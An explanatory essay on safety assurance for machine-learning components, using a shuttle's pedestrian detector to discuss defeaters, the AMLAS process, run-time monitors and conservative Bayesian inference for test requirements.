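The test report (E1) is the only evidence of how often the detector misses people, so without it the case could not support any miss rate. If the team removed E2, the case would still include the 30,000 encounters, but there would be no reason to think they were typical.

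Suppose the data-quality clause requires at least 50 encounters for every combination of conditions on the ODD list. The developers have listed eight kinds of road user, four levels of light and three kinds of weather, which makes 96 combinations. An assessor can count the recordings in each and write E2 in a few days. Because the clause does not require anyone to check whether eight kinds of road user are enough, the case needs C3, and a folder of certificates could easily omit it.

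C5 matters because if the people labelling the recordings overlook a man in a dark doorway and the detector overlooks him too, the report omits the miss. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

### A new scooter arrives

In September the university starts renting out low, reclining scooters with canopies, which were unknown when the developers wrote the ODD list. A reviewer adds a defeater to the case: "The test set contains no reclining scooters, and the detector may not recognise their riders."

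The defeater attacks C3, because the list of road users is no longer complete. SC1 depends on C3, and C1 depends on SC1, so both lose their support. Barrett and colleagues treat a claim as unsupported both while such a doubt remains open and when an investigation confirms it. E2 is unaffected. The recordings still cover all 96 combinations on the old list, and the operator's certificate is still correct.

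For now this is an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt the inference. If tests showed the detector missing the riders, it would become a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim itself is false. Even if the scooters make up only 1% of encounters, a detector that missed all their riders would have an overall miss rate of about one in 100, or 100 times the limit.

The team has several ways to respond:

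- It can test the detector on the scooters. A representative set of 30,000 encounters would have included about 300 of them, and 300 without a miss would restore C1. But they would show only that the detector misses fewer than about one rider in 100, so the operator would still have to decide whether these riders need a limit of their own.
- It can retrain the network, in which case E1 describes a network that is no longer on the shuttle.
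- It can ban the scooters from the shuttle's route, which narrows the ODD but adds a claim that riders obey the ban. If one in 20 ignored it and the detector missed them all, it would miss one person in 2,000 from this cause alone.
- It can dismiss the doubt, perhaps because the university owns only three of the scooters.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, including its possible impact, the reasons for accepting or dismissing it, and the assumptions behind those reasons. If the team dismissed the doubt about scooters because there were only three, the card would record that number, so a reviewer would know to reopen the question when the university bought 50.

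*Assurance 2.0* aims to make such doubts easier to find. Bloomfield and Rushby want each reasoning step to be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are. Any doubt about the conclusion must then be a doubt about something written down. They suggest marking gaps in an incomplete case with an unsupported side claim that amounts to "something missing here". They also recommend countercases, which argue for the opposite of the top claim. The shuttle's operator could pay a second team to spend a week arguing that the detector misses more than one person in 10,000.

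They consider a case finished when the people who wrote it have looked comprehensively for doubts, dealt with any that would change the conclusion, and consciously decided to accept the doubts that remain.

Standards could help companies search for defeaters, since a company is more likely to overlook a problem it has never met. In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where officials and outside specialists looked for defeaters, then built the results into the defence templates. A standards committee could do the same and publish the defeaters it finds. It could also require operators to review their ODD lists every term, which would probably reveal the scooters before there was a collision.

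### AMLAS

AMLAS is a process for producing this kind of argument. Six researchers at the University of York published the first version in February 2021 as guidance, although it uses "shall" for required steps, as standards do. It has six stages, which run alongside the development of the network:

1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the ML component has to meet.
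2. **Requirements.** It translates them into requirements on the network's performance and robustness.
3. **Data.** It specifies, collects and checks the data.
4. **Learning.** It trains the network and tests it internally.
5. **Verification.** It tests the network on data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** It installs the network and tests it as part of the system.

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, which is a diagram with blanks for the system's details. The diagrams use Goal Structuring Notation, an alternative to CAE. When the team fills in all the patterns, it has a safety case for the component.

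At the data stage, the team writes requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, which is more specific than a clause asking for "adequate" data. For the shuttle, relevance might mean that the camera in the recordings sits at the same height as the one on the vehicle. Balance concerns how the samples are distributed. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men.

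A network that reads road signs illustrates completeness. Its data should cover 43 types of sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might show that the data lack a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team does not have to fill every gap, but it must explain why each gap it leaves is acceptable.

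Under AMLAS, developers do not see the verification data, because a network can learn to handle particular examples without improving on similar ones. AMLAS also calls for these data to concentrate on difficult conditions, which helps to find faults but complicates the claim about the miss rate. Suppose half of the 30,000 test encounters took place at dusk, when only a tenth of real encounters do. A run without a miss would then support a limit of only about one in 5,600, because just 15,000 test encounters would cover the conditions in which the other nine-tenths of real encounters occur. The team would need either a second test set with a typical mix of conditions or more encounters in daylight.

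AMLAS starts from safety requirements that someone else has set, including the acceptable level of risk, and the argument explicitly assumes that they are correct. If the operator had chosen a limit of one miss in 100, the developers could follow AMLAS perfectly and produce a sound case for a dangerous detector. AMLAS also focuses on supervised learning done before the system enters service, though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it for systems that learn by trial and error.

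The published example closest to the shuttle is SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for its ML component and reports that the AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists applications of AMLAS and similar methods to other driving software, including the part of Baidu's open-source Apollo system that predicts how other road users will move. In healthcare, the University of York's *New process to help tech firms develop safer AI* (2022) describes a project with NHS Digital and the British Standards Institution to help manufacturers meet regulatory requirements.

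In a 2025 journal article, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the same six researchers (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues) report that AMLAS has been used in healthcare, cars and aerospace and has informed policy and industry guidance. These uses are good evidence that engineers can apply AMLAS. To find out whether it leads to safer detectors, researchers would need a comparison such as the fault-seeding experiment described earlier.

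*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and having few supporting software tools. The first criticism matters for the shuttle because the scooters arrived after the developers had finished. AMLAS lets a team return to earlier stages, but the operator would need another process to recognise when the team should do so.

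### Run-time monitors

The operator could instead depend less on the neural network. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft with editions from 2017 and 2021, explains how to do this with run-time assurance. In this approach, a monitor hands control to a simple backup if it finds that the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the two editions as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance.

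Adding a conventional guard to a machine-learning system moves part of the safety claim to a component that engineers can understand. Suppose a neural network flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the edge. The claim that the drone stays inside then depends on ordinary software, to which the older standards apply. Bloomfield and Rushby call such systems "assuredly guarded".

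The shuttle could have a laser scanner that stops it for any solid object in its path within 6 metres, a little more than its stopping distance of 5 metres. The scanner would not have to recognise people, so reclining scooters would make no difference as long as they reflected the laser. The neural network would still be useful, because it could slow the shuttle gently when someone was 20 metres away, so that the scanner rarely had to stop it. Nuclear plants combine systems in a similar way. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a highly assured shutdown system acts only if both fail.

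*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that the monitor needs a higher level of assurance than the function it checks. Designers can accidentally undermine this, for example by passing the scanner's readings through the same image-processing program as the camera's. A fault in that program could then disable both, so the program would need the same assurance as the scanner.

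For many vehicles, no adequate monitor exists. At 50 km/h, with the same reaction time and gentle braking, the shuttle would need 39 metres to stop. On a winding street, the 39 metres ahead would contain lampposts, parked cars and people waiting on the pavement. The shuttle would be useless if the scanner stopped it for all of them, but a scanner that ignored objects beside the road would react too late to a child running out. The monitor would therefore have to recognise people itself.

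Existing automatic emergency braking systems show the difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which these systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at junctions. Braking is also sometimes the wrong response, for example when a vehicle is blocking an ambulance.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor with a simpler perception system that ignored categories and treated her as an obstacle might have done better, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it would be difficult to justify confidence in such a monitor if it also relied on machine learning.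 The same problem affects monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data, since many of these also use machine learning.

Sometimes the operator can change the system's job instead of the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle its own track, so it would no longer need sophisticated perception. The main claim would then be that people are kept off the track.

### Putting a number on prior confidence

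The case for the shuttle uses compliance to support side claims. Compliance could also justify some of the prior confidence that lets aircraft makers test less. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a way to calculate how much testing that confidence can replace.

Ordinary Bayesian methods require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could do this honestly, and when tests reveal no failures, the result depends heavily on what they assumed. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a limited belief and assumes the worst about everything else. In the simplest version, the assessor believes with probability *t* that the system never fails. Otherwise, it fails with some unknown probability *q* on each demand (each time someone needs it).

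A flawed system survives *n* demands with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. By Bayes' theorem, after *n* demands without a failure, the probability that the system is flawed is

(1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)^*n* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)^*n*).

Multiplying by *q* gives the expected probability of failure on the next demand. Since nobody knows *q*, the assessor uses the value that makes the result worst:

expected failure probability ≤ max over *q* of (1 − *t*)*q*(1 − *q*)^*n* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)^*n*).

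This is a special case of a theorem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). The worst *q* is neither very large nor very small, because a system that failed often would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and one that hardly ever failed would do little harm.

For *t* = 0.9 and *n* = 1,000, the worst *q* is about one in 960. The assessor starts with a 10% chance that the system is flawed. A flawed system with that *q* passes the tests about 35% of the time, so passing them lowers the chance of a flaw to about 3.8%. Multiplying that by one in 960 gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

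| Prior confidence *t* | Limit after 1,000 demands without failure | Demands needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | about 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2,800 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | about 390 |

Raising *t* from 0.1 to 0.9 is worth as much as 28 times more testing. (These limits are on the expected failure probability, so they are not directly comparable with the 30,000 encounters needed for 95% confidence.)

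Engineers can plausibly hope that the laser scanner's software never fails, because it has a short specification and they can examine every line and perhaps prove it correct. That hope is not plausible for a pedestrian detector, which will always misread some combination of posture, clothing and light. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that software for autonomous vehicles "cannot be expected to be fault-free". With *t* = 0 the formula gives no useful limit, however long the tests run.

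Zhao and colleagues therefore start from a different belief: a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. They also set a lower limit on the rate, because even a vehicle with perfect software can have a tyre burst. Rearranging their result for tests without a failure, the number needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* is approximately

*n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε).

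They take *p* as the rate of fatal accidents for American drivers and ε as a hundredth of that. With θ = 0.9, a vehicle needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. With θ = 0.1, it needs 476 million, compared with 275 million under the 3/*r* rule. For the shuttle's detector, with *p* at one in 10,000 and ε at one in a million, the formula requires about 7,500 encounters when θ is 0.9, about 30,000 when it is 0.5, and about 52,000 when it is 0.1.

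Strong prior confidence does not help much once failures occur. In one example, a fleet has had 43 fatal accidents and its operator wants to show that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers. CBI with a prior confidence of θ = 0.9 requires about 79 billion miles of driving, compared with 5 billion under the classical method.

The method also applies to updates. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the new one must drive about 19 million more. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. A change-control standard would therefore have to justify high confidence that the new version is no worse before an operator could rely much on the old version's record.

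All these reductions in testing depend on where *t* or θ comes from. If an assessor were already 95% confident that the detector met its goal, the formula would require no tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults over long operation. For a standard, asking for that fraction is close to asking whether the standard is validated in the strong sense.

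Such a record would take a long time to build. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of compliant detectors meet their goal, researchers would need to test 29 separately developed detectors and find that all of them met it (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If the goal were one miss in a million, each detector would have to go about three million encounters without a miss, for a total of about 87 million. Until a standard has such a record, an operator who uses CBI should publish the result for several values of θ, including low ones.

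The scanner is a better candidate for prior confidence, and Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest basing such confidence on simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning. Even then, an assessor would rely partly on judgement, because there is no published record of how often software that complies with the older standards is free of faults. For systems that depend on AI, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, expect that combining several extensions to conventional methods "may go some way" towards closing the gaps in assurance, but that would not justify a θ of 0.9.

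### Will compliance displace judgement?

People who distrust standards may fear that if an assurance case accepts certificates, busy teams will fill it with them. A certificate is quicker to obtain than an argument and easier to defend after an accident. Teams can misuse argument templates in the same way, and Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. Measuring confidence numerically does not remove the problem, because people can manipulate the measures to create what *Defeater Cards* calls an "illusion of rigor". For example, an operator could claim a θ of 0.9 because the developers followed a respected standard, then use that figure to cut its test programme by three-quarters.

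The fear is justified, but leaving standards out would not protect anyone's judgement. The shuttle's developers, who want it to pass, would then decide what counts as a miss, which conditions to record and how carefully to check the labels. An outside assessor would have to examine each of these choices from scratch. If a standard settles the routine ones, the assessor has more time to walk around the campus and notice the scooters.

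A reviewer can check what a certificate supports in the case by removing it. In the shuttle's case, removing the assessor's report on the data leaves a specific gap in the support for C2, which the team could fill by counting the recordings again. If removing the certificate instead left the top claim with no support, the team would have used compliance in place of an argument. The reviewer should also try removing the test report. If the team still considered its case complete, it would be relying on the certificate to show how the detector behaves.
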